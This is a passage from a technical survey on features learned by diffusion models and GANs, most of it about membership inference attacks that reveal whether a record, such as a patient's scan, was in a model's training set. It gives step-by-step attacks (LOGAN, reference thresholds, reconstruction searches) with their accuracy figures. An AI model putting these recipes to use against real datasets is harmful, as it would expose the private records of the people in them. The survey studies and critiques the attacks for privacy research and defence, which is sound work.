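| EDM, a diffusion U-Net | 2022 | 36 million | 91.4% | 98.1% |
| DiT, a diffusion transformer | 2022 | 314 million | 84.3% | 98.4% |

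EDM's small lead over SimCLR does not show which method is better. A SimCLR encoder with 375 million parameters reached 95.3% with a probe and 98.6% after fine-tuning. DiT's training had also used ImageNet's labels, although Xiang and colleagues left the label input empty when they tested it.

DiT has nearly the worst probe result in the table and the best result after fine-tuning. A linear probe only measures information that a weighted sum of the features can extract, so a low score does not mean that the information is missing. Similarly, an attacker with a more flexible classifier may be able to recover a sensitive attribute that a linear probe cannot.

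Developers now use diffusion features for much more than classification. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that label every pixel, pick out individual objects, group unlabelled images, or learn a task from very few labelled examples. It also covers similar methods for flow-based models, which learn a direct path from noise to data. The useful information is spread over many layers and noise levels, and different tasks draw on different parts of it. In text-to-image models, for instance, the layers that connect the caption to the picture also indicate where each named object is. It would be hard to support all these uses with a single feature vector per image, so a developer who wants to do so has a reason to release the whole network.

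### Classifying by denoising error

A diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input can also classify images without a probe. This calls for labelled training data, so it isn't unsupervised, but it reuses an ordinary generative model. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

If all labels are equally common, the most likely label, y, is the one under which the model finds the image, x, most probable. A diffusion model cannot calculate that probability in one step, but its denoising error can stand in for it. Up to constants, log p(x | y) is approximately the negative of the average of

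‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

over many noise samples and noise levels, where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The classifier adds noise to the image, runs the network once for each label, repeats this with fresh noise, and picks the label with the lowest average error. If the error for a photograph averages 0.112 with the label "blond" and 0.118 with "not blond", the classifier answers "blond". The method is slow. With 1,000 labels and 100 noise samples, classifying one image takes 100,000 passes through the network.

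In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with a label in the training data. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, includes very few blond men, so an ordinary classifier learns to predict hair colour from a person's apparent gender. Once this shortcut gives the right answer for most portraits, further training does little to make the classifier learn about hair. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it must learn other features as well.

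All the models were trained from scratch and compared on five benchmarks, four of images and one of text. The generative classifier for text was a language model that received the label as its first token. The generative classifiers did best on all five benchmarks when the shortcut failed or the data came from a new source. On Camelyon, where the training tissue slides came from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth, they reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the best conventional method. On CelebA the margin was tiny, with 69.4% compared with 68.9% on each classifier's worst group of people.

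On ordinary test data, the generative classifiers did better than standard classifiers on three of the benchmarks and worse on two. On the text benchmark, which consists of online comments, their accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for a standard classifier.

Modeling the whole input can weaken privacy. Training a network to account for every part of a tissue slide can lead it to encode details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a particular hospital stains its samples. Some of those details may help identify a record.

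### Borrowing features from other encoders

Much recent work improves diffusion models by using features from other models. In REPA, a 2024 method, the denoising network trains on its usual task and also learns to make the features in one of its intermediate layers similar, patch by patch, to those of the DINOv2 encoder. According to the survey by Xu, Huang and colleagues, this made training more than 17 times faster for one model.

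A speed-up of that size suggests that denoising alone is a slow way to learn what an image shows. The survey also describes HASTE, a study of REPA which found that matching DINOv2 helped for roughly the first 200,000 training steps and made little difference for the next 200,000. After that, matching could start to do harm, because DINOv2's features lack the fine detail that a generator needs. HASTE therefore stops the matching partway through.

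Diffusion models can also do much of this without a separate pretrained encoder. In SRA, the early layers of a diffusion model learn to match the later layers of a slowly updated copy of the same model. SRA reached an FID of 1.58, compared with 1.42 for REPA (lower is better). These studies measure training speed and generated image quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the features would work for classification.

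Many diffusion models work on images that a VAE has compressed. Representation autoencoders (RAEs) replace the VAE's encoder with a pretrained DINOv2 encoder. The diffusion model then learns to generate DINOv2 features, and a decoder turns them into images. The survey reports an FID of 1.13 for the best version and 47 times faster training.

Reusing a pretrained encoder also changes which parts of a model can hold information about the training data. In an RAE, as in a discriminator built on a frozen encoder, the developer's own data can affect only the newly trained parts, which in an RAE are the diffusion model and the decoder. With REPA, the images used to train DINOv2 indirectly influence the finished model's weights, even though that model contains no copy of DINOv2.

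### Three ways of handing features on

Regardless of how a network learned its features, its developer can let others use them through an online interface, share the frozen weights, or share weights fine-tuned for a new task. These three options differ considerably in how much a recipient can see.

With an interface, the recipient sends an input and gets back a feature vector. The provider decides which layer the vector comes from and, for a diffusion model, how much noise to add. The recipient can't see the other layers or compute gradients, but can send slightly altered copies of an image and compare the results. If the provider adds fresh noise each time, the recipient can send the same image repeatedly and average the vectors. The provider can limit and log queries. The recipient has to share every input with the provider, which a hospital may not be allowed to do.

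Someone who receives frozen weights can run the network privately and as often as they like. They can read every layer, choose any noise level and compute gradients. If they have the whole denoising network, they can also generate images and measure the denoising error for any record. The developer can limit this access by cutting the network off at the layer that gives the best features, as Xiang and colleagues did before fine-tuning. The recipient then lacks the layers that produce the noise estimate, but may be able to train replacements.

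Fine-tuned weights carry traces of two datasets, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already reflect the upstream data and changes them using the downstream records. The recipient has the same access to layers and gradients as with frozen weights, but usually cannot tell from a single weight which dataset shaped it. But if the upstream weights are public, the recipient can subtract them from the fine-tuned ones to see how much fine-tuning changed each weight.

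## Membership inference from a discriminator's score

Anyone with a GAN's discriminator can compute a real-or-generated score for any record. If training records tend to score higher than other records from the same population, the score also works as a membership test. The test's accuracy depends mainly on how much the discriminator has overfitted.

### Why training records score higher

The formula D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)) describes a discriminator fitted to the whole population. Training uses a finite set of records, and the discriminator that does best on those records follows the same formula with the distribution of the training set in place of p_real.

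Suppose a population consists of 1,000 equally likely images, 100 of them are in the training set, and the generator produces all 1,000 equally often. Each image has a probability of 0.001 in both the population and the generator's output, so the discriminator fitted to the population gives each one a score of 0.5. In the training set, each of the 100 members has a probability of 0.01 and the other 900 images have a probability of 0. The discriminator fitted to the training set therefore gives every member a score of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91 and every non-member a score of 0, so an attacker could identify all the members with no false positives.

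The gap narrows but doesn't close if the generator starts to copy the training set. If half of the generator's output consists of copies of members and the rest is spread evenly over all 1,000 images, each member has a probability of 0.0055 under the generator and scores about 0.65. Non-members still score 0, because the generator sometimes produces them but the training set doesn't contain them.

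Real discriminators usually stay well short of this extreme. A network of limited size can't store an arbitrary score for every image, and developers often stop training before it has fitted the training set exactly. The generator also keeps changing, so the discriminator has to keep adjusting to new flaws. Networks also tend to give similar images similar scores, and some GAN designs enforce this with a Lipschitz constraint:

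|D(x) − D(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two images, and L limits how fast the score can change. If L = 0.1 and a member scores 0.9, any image within a distance of 2 must score at least 0.7, even if it was not in the training set. The constraint therefore protects a record best when the population contains many similar ones, and it protects unusual records least.

*Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) linked leakage to the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The paper supported this link with mathematical analysis and membership attacks, and found that Lipschitz constraints reduced leakage. Simplifying the discriminator also helps. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) compared discriminators of different strengths on MNIST digits. The weaker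 ones gave more similar scores to training and held-out images, which made the attack less accurate, but the attack still did much better than guessing against even the weakest discriminator.

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to membership. For instance, if a generator produces too few faces with glasses, the discriminator will give all such faces higher scores, and a non-member with glasses may score higher than a member without them. An attacker could correct for this by training shadow models and comparing an image's score with its scores from discriminators that never trained on it.

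### The LOGAN attack

The first membership attacks on generative models came from Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *LOGAN*. Their white-box attack assumes that the attacker has the discriminator, a pool of candidate records that includes the training set, and the number of training records, n. It works as follows:

1. Run every candidate x through the discriminator and record its score, D(x).
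2. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Label the top n candidates as members.

The attacker doesn't have to train anything or examine the weights, so an online service that returned the discriminator's score would be just as vulnerable. Hayes and colleagues also describe a black-box attack for someone who has only the generator's samples and trains a new discriminator on them.

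Most of the experiments used a GAN trained on a random 10% of a dataset, with the whole dataset as the pool, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The training sets contained 1,323 images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs from the web, and 6,000 from CIFAR-10. Another experiment used a GAN trained on all the LFW photographs of the ten people who appear most often, which make up 12.2% of the dataset.

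They attacked three kinds of GAN: DCGAN; DCGAN+VAE, in which one network serves as both the GAN's generator and the VAE's decoder; and BEGAN, whose discriminator reconstructs its input images. The table gives the share of records labelled as members that really were members.

| Model under attack | LFW, ten people | LFW, random 10% | CIFAR-10, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 80% after 100 epochs, 98% after 400 | 100% after 250 epochs | 100% after 400 epochs |
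| DCGAN+VAE | 80% after 100 epochs, 97% after 400 | 100% after 250 epochs | 10–20% until about epoch 250, 80% after 400 |
| BEGAN | 60% after 400 epochs | 62% after 400 epochs | 19% at the end of training |
| Random guessing | 12% | 10% | 10% |

The DCGAN+VAE trained on CIFAR-10 leaked very little for 250 epochs (passes through the training set) but a great deal by 400, so the length of training can matter as much as the choice of model. BEGAN leaked much less on CIFAR-10, yet Hayes and colleagues judged its images to be good.

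They also trained a DCGAN on retinal photographs showing diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The training set consisted of the images graded 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, about 17,500 of the 88,702 in the dataset. The attack was right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The results for the retinal images and the ten people may overstate how much the discriminator memorised, because the members differed systematically from the non-members. Every member in the retinal test had a grade of 2 or more, and every non-member had a grade of 0 or 1. The discriminator could therefore have given higher scores to images with signs of disease without memorising any patient's image. It could also have recognised the ten people's faces without memorising particular photographs of them. In AnoGAN's tests, a discriminator's score separated healthy from diseased patches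 with an AUC of only 0.72, so disease alone probably doesn't explain the 95%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed. The random subsets of LFW and CIFAR-10 don't have this problem, and the attack on DCGAN was perfect on both.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Since the attack labels exactly n records as members, its accuracy, a, is both its precision and its true-positive rate. If the pool also contains m non-members, the attack wrongly labels (1 − a)n of them, so

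false-positive rate = (1 − a) × n / m

When the training set is 10% of the pool, m = 9n, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a false-positive rate of 2.2%, and an accuracy of 60% to 4.4%. A perfect result has a false-positive rate of 0, which would meet even a very strict standard. The intermediate results are harder to judge because Hayes and colleagues did not report how many members the attack would catch at a low false-positive rate such as 0.1%.

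Olagoke and colleagues restate LOGAN's CIFAR-10 results for DCGAN as a true-positive rate slightly below 0.4 after 100 epochs and almost 1 after 200, at a false-positive rate of 0.2. That false-positive rate doesn't fit LOGAN's design. If 40% of the n records that the attack labels as members really are members, it has mislabelled 0.6n of the 9n non-members, or 6.7%. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, precision would be only 18%, not the 40% that the design implies.

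### Attacking without knowing the size of the training set

LOGAN's attack requires n and a pool that contains the training records. Someone who wants to know whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set may have neither. They need a score threshold to apply to a single record.

*Tunable Privacy Risk Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaabachi, Briki and colleagues, 2024) sets this threshold using reference data. The attacker runs fresh records from the same population through the discriminator and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of them exceed. With 10,000 reference scans and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The attacker classifies any candidate that scores above it as a member. The method needs a lot of reference data, since 200 scans would be too few to set a false-positive rate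 below 0.5% with any confidence. The reference scans also have to resemble the training data, because scans from a different type of machine might have different scores for reasons unrelated to membership.

The researchers compared this method with LOGAN on DCGANs trained on small greyscale medical images. For each dataset, they trained four models that differed only in their random seed. The table shows the averages.

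| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, LOGAN | Balanced accuracy, reference threshold | Precision, reference threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, chest X-rays | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| ChestMNIST, chest X-rays | 88% | 90% | 96% |
| OCTMNIST, retinal scans | 82% | 83% | 87% |

Kaabachi and colleagues reported the best value across many thresholds, so the figures estimate the highest risk rather than an attacker's typical success. In their results, LOGAN's precision equals its balanced accuracy, which implies that about half the candidates were members. If only 10% were members, the precisions in the last column would fall to roughly 30%, 74% and 43%. All three are below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require to call an attack reliable.

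Leakage also varied considerably between models trained in the same way. On ChestMNIST, the balanced accuracy of the reference-threshold attack averaged 90% across the four seeds, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so at least one model leaked far less than the others. A developer who finds little leakage in one GAN therefore can't assume that the next will be equally safe, even with the same settings and data.

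### The effect of training time and dataset size

Hayes and colleagues trained on small datasets for a long time. When their attack on the random LFW subset became perfect, the discriminator had processed each of the 1,323 images about 250 times. By comparison, Radford and colleagues trained their DCGAN for five passes through about three million bedroom photographs.

Hayes and colleagues argue that their training was not unusually long, because GANs need hundreds of epochs to produce good images. They note that the original DCGAN and BEGAN experiments used about 2 and 1.5 times as many network updates as theirs, after adjusting for the size of the training set. In the experiment with ten people, the attack became more accurate as the generated images improved, so stopping early to protect privacy may reduce image quality.

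*PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) ran the same attack on ordinary GANs as a baseline for a new defence, and the attack was less accurate than in LOGAN. Mukherjee and colleagues again trained on 10% of each dataset, this time for 500 epochs. The attack was right 47% of the time on MNIST, 53% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 72% on both LFW and CIFAR-10. Part of the gap may come from differences in the training and the networks. *PrivGAN* used batches of 256 images instead of 32, so each epoch had about an eighth as many updates, and it used simpler networks for every dataset except CIFAR-10. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack became more accurate with more epochs.

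They also calculated an upper limit for any attack that uses only the discriminator's score. They divided the range of scores into bins and compared P_i, the share of training records in bin i, with Q_i, the share of held-out records in that bin. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TVD = ½ Σ |P_i − Q_i|

An attacker using the binned scores maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate by answering "member" for every bin in which P_i is larger than Q_i. This maximum equals the TVD, and the corresponding balanced accuracy is (1 + TVD) / 2. The TVD was 0.44 for MNIST, 0.67 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.76 for LFW and 0.91 for CIFAR-10, so the highest possible balanced accuracies range from 72% to about 95%.

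LOGAN's simple rule falls well short of the limit on CIFAR-10 but comes close on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy of 72% corresponds to a true-positive rate of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, a difference of 0.69 compared with a limit of 0.91. On MNIST, the difference is 0.41 and the limit is 0.44. A real attacker can't reach the limit directly, because calculating P_i requires knowing the members, but reference data could help them choose a better threshold.

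An experiment by Rajotte and Ng (2020), in *Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture*, seems to show that a larger training set makes memorisation easier. It should make memorisation harder, because the discriminator has less capacity for each record. Rajotte and Ng trained separate GANs on different fractions of the MNIST images for each digit, and plotted histograms of the discriminator's scores for training and held-out images. For the digit 0, the two histograms were clearly distinct when the GAN had trained on all the available data, and closer together at 50% and 20%. LOGAN's attack also became less accurate as the training set shrank.

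However, Rajotte and Ng trained each of these GANs for 250 epochs regardless of the amount of data, so a GAN with five times as many images also received about five times as many updates. With only 4% or 5% of the data, the generator produced only noise, which a discriminator can easily distinguish from handwriting without learning the details of any particular image. The experiment therefore suggests that a barely trained GAN leaks little, but dataset size and training time changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

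The digit 1 was an exception, because its training and held-out scores were similar even with a large training set. Rajotte and Ng suggest that there are fewer ways to write a 1, so the images are harder to tell apart. This fits the earlier argument that a record with many near neighbours in the population is hard to single out.

These results are all difficult to extend to GANs trained on millions of records. Hayes and colleagues state that their white-box attack was almost perfect at every training set size they tested, up to 90% of a dataset (54,000 images for CIFAR-10). But they give no figures for it in these tests, and when 90% of the candidates are members, guessing that a candidate is a member is right 90% of the time. Developers who train on millions of images usually make fewer passes through the data, which should reduce the average leak, but a few unusual records, such as a scan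 of a rare disease, could still leak seriously.

### A test on generated music

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) ran LOGAN's attack on MuseGAN, which generates symbolic music (notes rather than audio) for five instruments. They trained one model on about half of their 26,000 samples for 20,000 rounds, and another on about 10% of the samples for 200,000 rounds to try to make it overfit.

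The attack was right 50.4% of the time against the first model and about 11% of the time against the second. Random guessing would have been right about 50% and 10% of the time, respectively, so the attack did little better than chance in both cases. Chow and colleagues describe the second result as even worse, although the accuracy expected from guessing was also much lower. The attack's accuracy against the second model peaked at 13.4%, with a true-positive rate of 0.134 and a false-positive rate of 0.097, and did not improve steadily with longer training.

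They suggest that music may resist this attack because it is highly repetitive, or that their models hadn't overfitted much. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since small datasets and long training don't guarantee overfitting. MuseGAN's discriminator also returns a raw score instead of a probability, as is common in GANs with a Lipschitz constraint, and such a constraint would limit memorisation for any kind of data. Separating these explanations would require comparing several GAN designs on the same music.

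### The discriminator's inner layers

These attacks all use only the discriminator's final score. None of the studies tests whether features from its inner layers reveal membership more clearly, and no published comparison appears to exist. The limit that Mukherjee and colleagues calculated covers only the information in the score, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has the features.

The features probably reveal more than the score. The final layer computes the score from the features, so anyone with the whole discriminator can use both. A discriminator might also give a training scan and a new scan the same score of 0.7 but represent them differently, because of the null space that Mao and colleagues describe.

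It is less clear that these differences would be related to membership. The training objective acts on the score, so it directly favors higher scores for training records but does not favor marking them in any other way. The generic features in the lower layers also probably depend less on any single record.

A fairly small experiment could show whether the discriminator's features leak membership information that its score does not. A researcher could train a GAN on 2,000 images, train a linear probe on the discriminator's features to separate 1,000 of those images from 1,000 non-members, and then test the probe on the remaining 1,000 members and another 1,000 non-members. The separate test set is needed because a probe with thousands of features could perfectly separate the 2,000 images it was trained on even if the features contained no information about membership. If the probe did better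 on the test set than a threshold on the score, the features would leak additional information.

Developers of anomaly detectors such as f-AnoGAN can share the discriminator without its final layer. This prevents a recipient from using LOGAN's attack directly, but the remaining features may still allow other forms of membership inference, depending on how much they reveal about the training data.

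## Membership inference with a rebuilt discriminator

If a developer releases only the generator or its samples, outsiders can't look up the original discriminator's scores, but the samples may still carry traces of the training records. An attacker can look for those traces by training a new network on the samples, or by checking how closely the generator can reproduce a particular record. In most tests these attacks are much weaker than an attack with the original discriminator, but some come close to it when the training set is small.

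### Training a new GAN on the samples

Hayes and colleagues proposed the first attack of this kind alongside their attack on the original discriminator. The attacker collects samples from the target generator and trains a new GAN with them as the real data. The new discriminator learns to give high scores to images that resemble the target's output. If the target has overfitted, its output lies unusually close to its training records, so those records should also score highly. The attacker then labels the n highest-scoring candidates as members, as in the attack on the original discriminator.

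The researchers attacked models trained for 400 epochs, always using a DCGAN as the attacker's model. The table gives the share of records labelled as members that really were members.

| Training set | Random guessing | Target: DCGAN | Target: DCGAN+VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ten people | 12% | 63% | 63% |
| LFW, random 10% | 10% | 40% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 10% | 37% | 20% |
| Retinal photographs | 20% | 22% | Not given |

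With DCGAN's original discriminator, accuracy was at least 95% on all four training sets. Withholding it therefore lowered accuracy considerably, although the attack on the random subsets was still about four times as accurate as guessing. The 63% result is harder to interpret because the members and non-members were again photographs of different people.

On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 37% corresponds to a false-positive rate of 7%, not the 20% that Olagoke and colleagues again quote. The attack needed only 1.6 million samples and about 42 minutes of training. Hayes and colleagues estimated the samples would cost $2,352 at the prices Google then charged for queries to its models.

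A simpler attack measured the average Euclidean distance from each candidate to many generated images and labelled the closest candidates as members. It did no better than guessing, probably because the average depends mostly on how ordinary an image is. A grey, low-contrast photograph is fairly close to almost any other image, whether or not the target model was trained on it.

The rebuilt discriminator has a weakness of its own. By the formula for the best discriminator, its ideal score is

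p_target(x) / (p_target(x) + p_attacker(x))

where p_target is the density of the target's output and p_attacker is the density of the output of the attacker's own generator. The score doesn't compare either of them with the real population. If the attacker's generator learned to imitate the target perfectly, every candidate would score 1/2 and the attack would fail.

### Help from known members

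Hayes and colleagues also report recovering "over 80%" of a training set with black-box access. This figure applies only to the retinal photographs, and only when the attacker already knows 30% of the training set and 30% of the other images. Accuracy was 81% with that knowledge and 22% without it. The same knowledge raised accuracy to 60% on the random LFW subset and 58% on CIFAR-10.

The retinal result is probably weak evidence of what the target memorised, because the members in that test all had more severe disease than the non-members. An attacker with labelled examples of both groups could train a discriminator to recognise the disease and get many answers right without using the target.

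It is also unclear whether the members that the attacker already knew should count toward the total recovered. The researchers describe the attacker's aim as recovering the full training set. If the known 30% count, the attack found only about 43% of the unknown members on LFW and 40% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the 40% and 37% it achieved without help.

In these experiments, when the attacker knew only some non-members, a classifier trained to separate them from the target's samples did no better than guessing on either dataset. A later attack with almost the same design was slightly more successful.

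### Comparing samples with reference data

Olagoke and colleagues train a classifier, which they call the Detector, to give high scores to generated samples and low scores to reference data. The attacker then uses its score for a candidate as a membership score. Let G(x) be the density of the generator's output at x, P(x) the density of the population and T(x) the density of the training set. The ideal Detector computes

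f*(x) = G(x) / (G(x) + P(x))

The researchers prove that this score gives the best possible attack if the generator's distribution is a mixture of the other two:

G = βP + (1 − β)T

Such a generator produces a fresh example from the population with probability β and otherwise copies a random training record. In that case, for any false-positive rate the attacker chooses, some threshold on f* identifies the largest possible share of members.

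Suppose β = 0.9 in the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely images, 100 of them in the training set. P is 0.001 for every image, and T is 0.01 for members and 0 for the others.

- For a member, G = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, so the score is 0.0019 / 0.0029 ≈ 0.66.
- For any other image, G = 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so the score is 0.0009 / 0.0019 ≈ 0.47.

A threshold of 0.5 separates members from non-members perfectly, even though only a tenth of the output is copies. A discriminator fitted exactly to the training set would give members a score of 0.01 / 0.0119 ≈ 0.84 and non-members 0. Withholding that discriminator leaves the attacker with a much narrower score gap, which the errors of a real classifier can easily hide.

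For the proof, suppose an attack flags a share FPR of fresh records and a share TPR of members. It then flags a share β × FPR + (1 − β) × TPR of generated samples. At a fixed false-positive rate, flagging more generated samples therefore means flagging more members. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to tell generated samples from fresh records at that rate is to set a threshold on G(x) / P(x). The score f* increases with this ratio, so a threshold on f* works equally well.

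Real GANs don't behave like this mixture. They tend to produce images that resemble training records without copying them, they may leave out some kinds of record, and their output has flaws that no real record has. Olagoke and colleagues found no exact copy of a training record among about a million synthetic genomes, whereas the mixture with β = 0.9 would have produced around 100,000.

Their classifiers also distinguished generated genomes from real ones with 93% to 99.9% accuracy. Under the mixture assumption, 97% accuracy would require at least 94% of the generator's output to be copies. There were no copies, so the classifiers must have relied mainly on flaws in the generated genomes, and these flaws may be unrelated to membership. The researchers think the Detector is probably far from the best possible attack, and use the theorem to explain why it beats guessing.

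### How well the Detector works

The genetic experiments used GANs trained on data from 3,000 or 6,500 people, with 805 to 10,000 genetic positions per person. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Detector identified 1.4% to 3.3% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing. An augmented version, which also receives statistics such as the candidate's distance from generated and reference records, identified 1.7% to 6.4%.

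At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the augmented version identified up to 1.6% of members. If 10% of the candidates were members, its precision would be about 64%. This is well below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require, but the leak is serious for the few people identified.

A plain distance comparison did better than either version on one of the GANs with only 805 positions, catching 7.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It compares a candidate's distance to the nearest generated record with its distance to the nearest reference record. With 10,000 positions from the same collection, it caught only 1.1%, possibly because distances between records become less informative with more positions.

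Olagoke and colleagues found less leakage from GANs trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against three of the four designs they tested, different versions of the Detector identified between 0.8% and 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The version that identified 2.2% against one design did worse than guessing against the other two, so an attacker would have trouble knowing in advance which version to trust. These GANs had about eight times as many training images as those in LOGAN's CIFAR-10 experiments, so the lower figures don't show that the Detector is a worse attack.

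DOMIAS, which van Breugel and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparison but estimates the densities separately. As Olagoke and colleagues describe it, the attacker compresses the records to fewer dimensions, fits one density model to the generated samples and another to the reference data, and scores each candidate by the ratio of the two densities, G(x) / P(x). In Olagoke and colleagues' image tests, DOMIAS was the best attack on DCGAN but did worse than guessing at low false-positive rates against two other designs.

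### Reconstructing a record with the generator

An overfitted generator should be able to reproduce its training records more closely than new ones. Chen and colleagues developed an attack that looks for the generated image closest to a candidate and labels the candidate a member if the distance is small. How the attacker searches depends on their access:

- With samples only, they take the closest match among the samples they have collected.
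- If they can choose the noise vector, they try different vectors and keep changes that bring the output closer to the candidate.
- With the generator's weights, they can also compute gradients, which make the search faster and more accurate. AnoGAN searches for the closest healthy scan in much the same way.

For faces, the last two searches minimise

L(x, z) = ‖x − G(z)‖² + 0.2 × LPIPS(x, G(z)) + 0.001 × (‖z‖² − d)²

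where G(z) is now the image that the generator produces from the noise vector z. The first term compares pixels. LPIPS compares features from a pretrained image network, so it is less sensitive to small differences between individual pixels. The last term discourages vectors of unusual length, since a random noise vector with d entries normally has a squared length close to d.

Some images are easy for any generator to reproduce. A plain portrait may have a small distance even if the target never trained on it, while a member wearing an elaborate hat may have a large one. Chen and colleagues correct for this by training a reference generator on separate data and subtracting its distance:

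calibrated distance = distance with the target − distance with the reference generator

Suppose the plain portrait is at distance 0.12 from the target generator and 0.11 from the reference generator, while the member with the hat is at 0.30 and 0.38. An attacker who compares only the distances from the target would wrongly pick the portrait as the member. Calibration subtracts the reference distance, which gives 0.01 for the portrait and −0.08 for the member, so the member correctly gets the lower score.

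The next table shows the AUC of attacks on models trained on 20,000 celebrity faces. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. PGGAN and WGAN-GP are two other GAN designs, and VAEGAN combines a GAN with a VAE.

| What the attacker uses | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, with calibrated reconstruction | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Samples, with a rebuilt discriminator | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
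| Control of the noise | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Generator weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Original discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

For the three ordinary GANs, the original discriminator leaks far more than anything else. VAEGAN's generator weights leak more than its discriminator does because the model is trained directly to reconstruct training records accurately. A plain VAE's weights leaked even more. The same attack reached 0.94 with those weights, but only 0.54 with the VAE's samples. Withholding the discriminator therefore offers little protection if the released generator was trained to reconstruct the records.

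These results probably come from an easier test than most attackers would face. The uncalibrated scores match those for training sets that contained every photograph of selected people, which meant that members and non-members showed different people. When Chen and colleagues chose the photographs at random, the score for the uncalibrated attack on PGGAN's weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

### The size of the training set

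How well withholding a discriminator protects against membership inference depends strongly on how many records the GAN trained on. Chen and colleagues tested this with medical records from intensive care patients, using WGAN-GP as the target. The table again shows AUC.

| What the attacker uses | 512 records | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, with calibrated reconstruction | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
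| Samples, with a rebuilt discriminator | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Generator weights | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Original discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With 512 patients, the samples leaked almost as much as the discriminator. With 8,192, the attacks on the samples were only slightly better than guessing, but the discriminator still leaked almost everything.

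The researchers conclude that membership privacy is "highly likely to be compromised" if a developer trains on fewer than 10,000 records and releases the model or its samples. Their results support this for the discriminator but less clearly for samples. On faces, the uncalibrated attack on PGGAN's samples had an AUC of 0.95 with 1,024 training images, 0.79 with 2,048 and 0.58 with 4,096. The type of GAN also matters. Samples from MedGAN, which is designed for medical records, gave an AUC of only 0.58 with 512 patients. Even when the AUC is low, the leak can be severe for a few patients.

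### Testing a whole set of records

Weak evidence about single records can add up across a set. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, score each candidate record by the share of generated samples that fall within a small distance of it. Samples farther away don't affect the score, unlike in the failed attack based on average distance. The attacker then receives two sets of 100 records, one from the training data and one from outside it, and guesses that the training set is the one with more of the 100 highest-scoring records.

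Against GANs trained on several image datasets, the attack picked the right set between 65% and 75% of the time. Against a VAE trained on handwritten digits, it picked the right set almost every time, although only about 60% of the individual records it labelled as members were correct. Random scores would put about 50 members among the top 100, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so getting 60 by chance is very unlikely.

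For the digits, this attack on a GAN's samples did better than the original discriminator's score, which was not significantly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 the discriminator was more useful, which Hilprecht and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the generated images.

The test is meant for regulators who suspect that a developer used a particular dataset without permission. It could also help a photographer with 100 pictures to check. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether one patient's scan was in the training set. The test also requires a comparable set of records that the developer certainly didn't use.

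### The guarantee that samples carry

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved that samples from an ordinary GAN have some differential privacy even if the developer adds no noise during training. For n samples from a GAN trained on m records, the guarantee holds for any ε above 0 with a δ of roughly

δ ≈ C × n / (m × ε × (1 − e^(−ε)))

where C depends on the networks. The proof assumes, among other things, that the discriminator's output is bounded and that training comes very close to the best possible generator. Any remaining training error increases δ, and a larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove it.

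The guarantee strengthens with more training records and weakens with more samples, but it is never strong. Lin and colleagues compare it with publishing n of the m original records at random, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. If a hospital published 100 of its 10,000 patient records this way, δ would be only 0.01, yet 100 patients would lose their privacy completely. A useful guarantee needs a δ far below 1/m, and the formula can't provide that at a reasonable ε, even for a single sample. If the developer publishes as many samples as there were training records, a natural size for a synthetic dataset, n/m is 1 and the guarantee offers almost no protection.

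It also doesn't cover the generator's weights. Anyone who has them can produce unlimited samples, so there is no fixed n to put into the formula.

Lin and colleagues also limit how well any membership attack on the samples can work. If r is the total variation distance between the generator's output and the population, then

AUC ≤ 1/2 + r − r²/2

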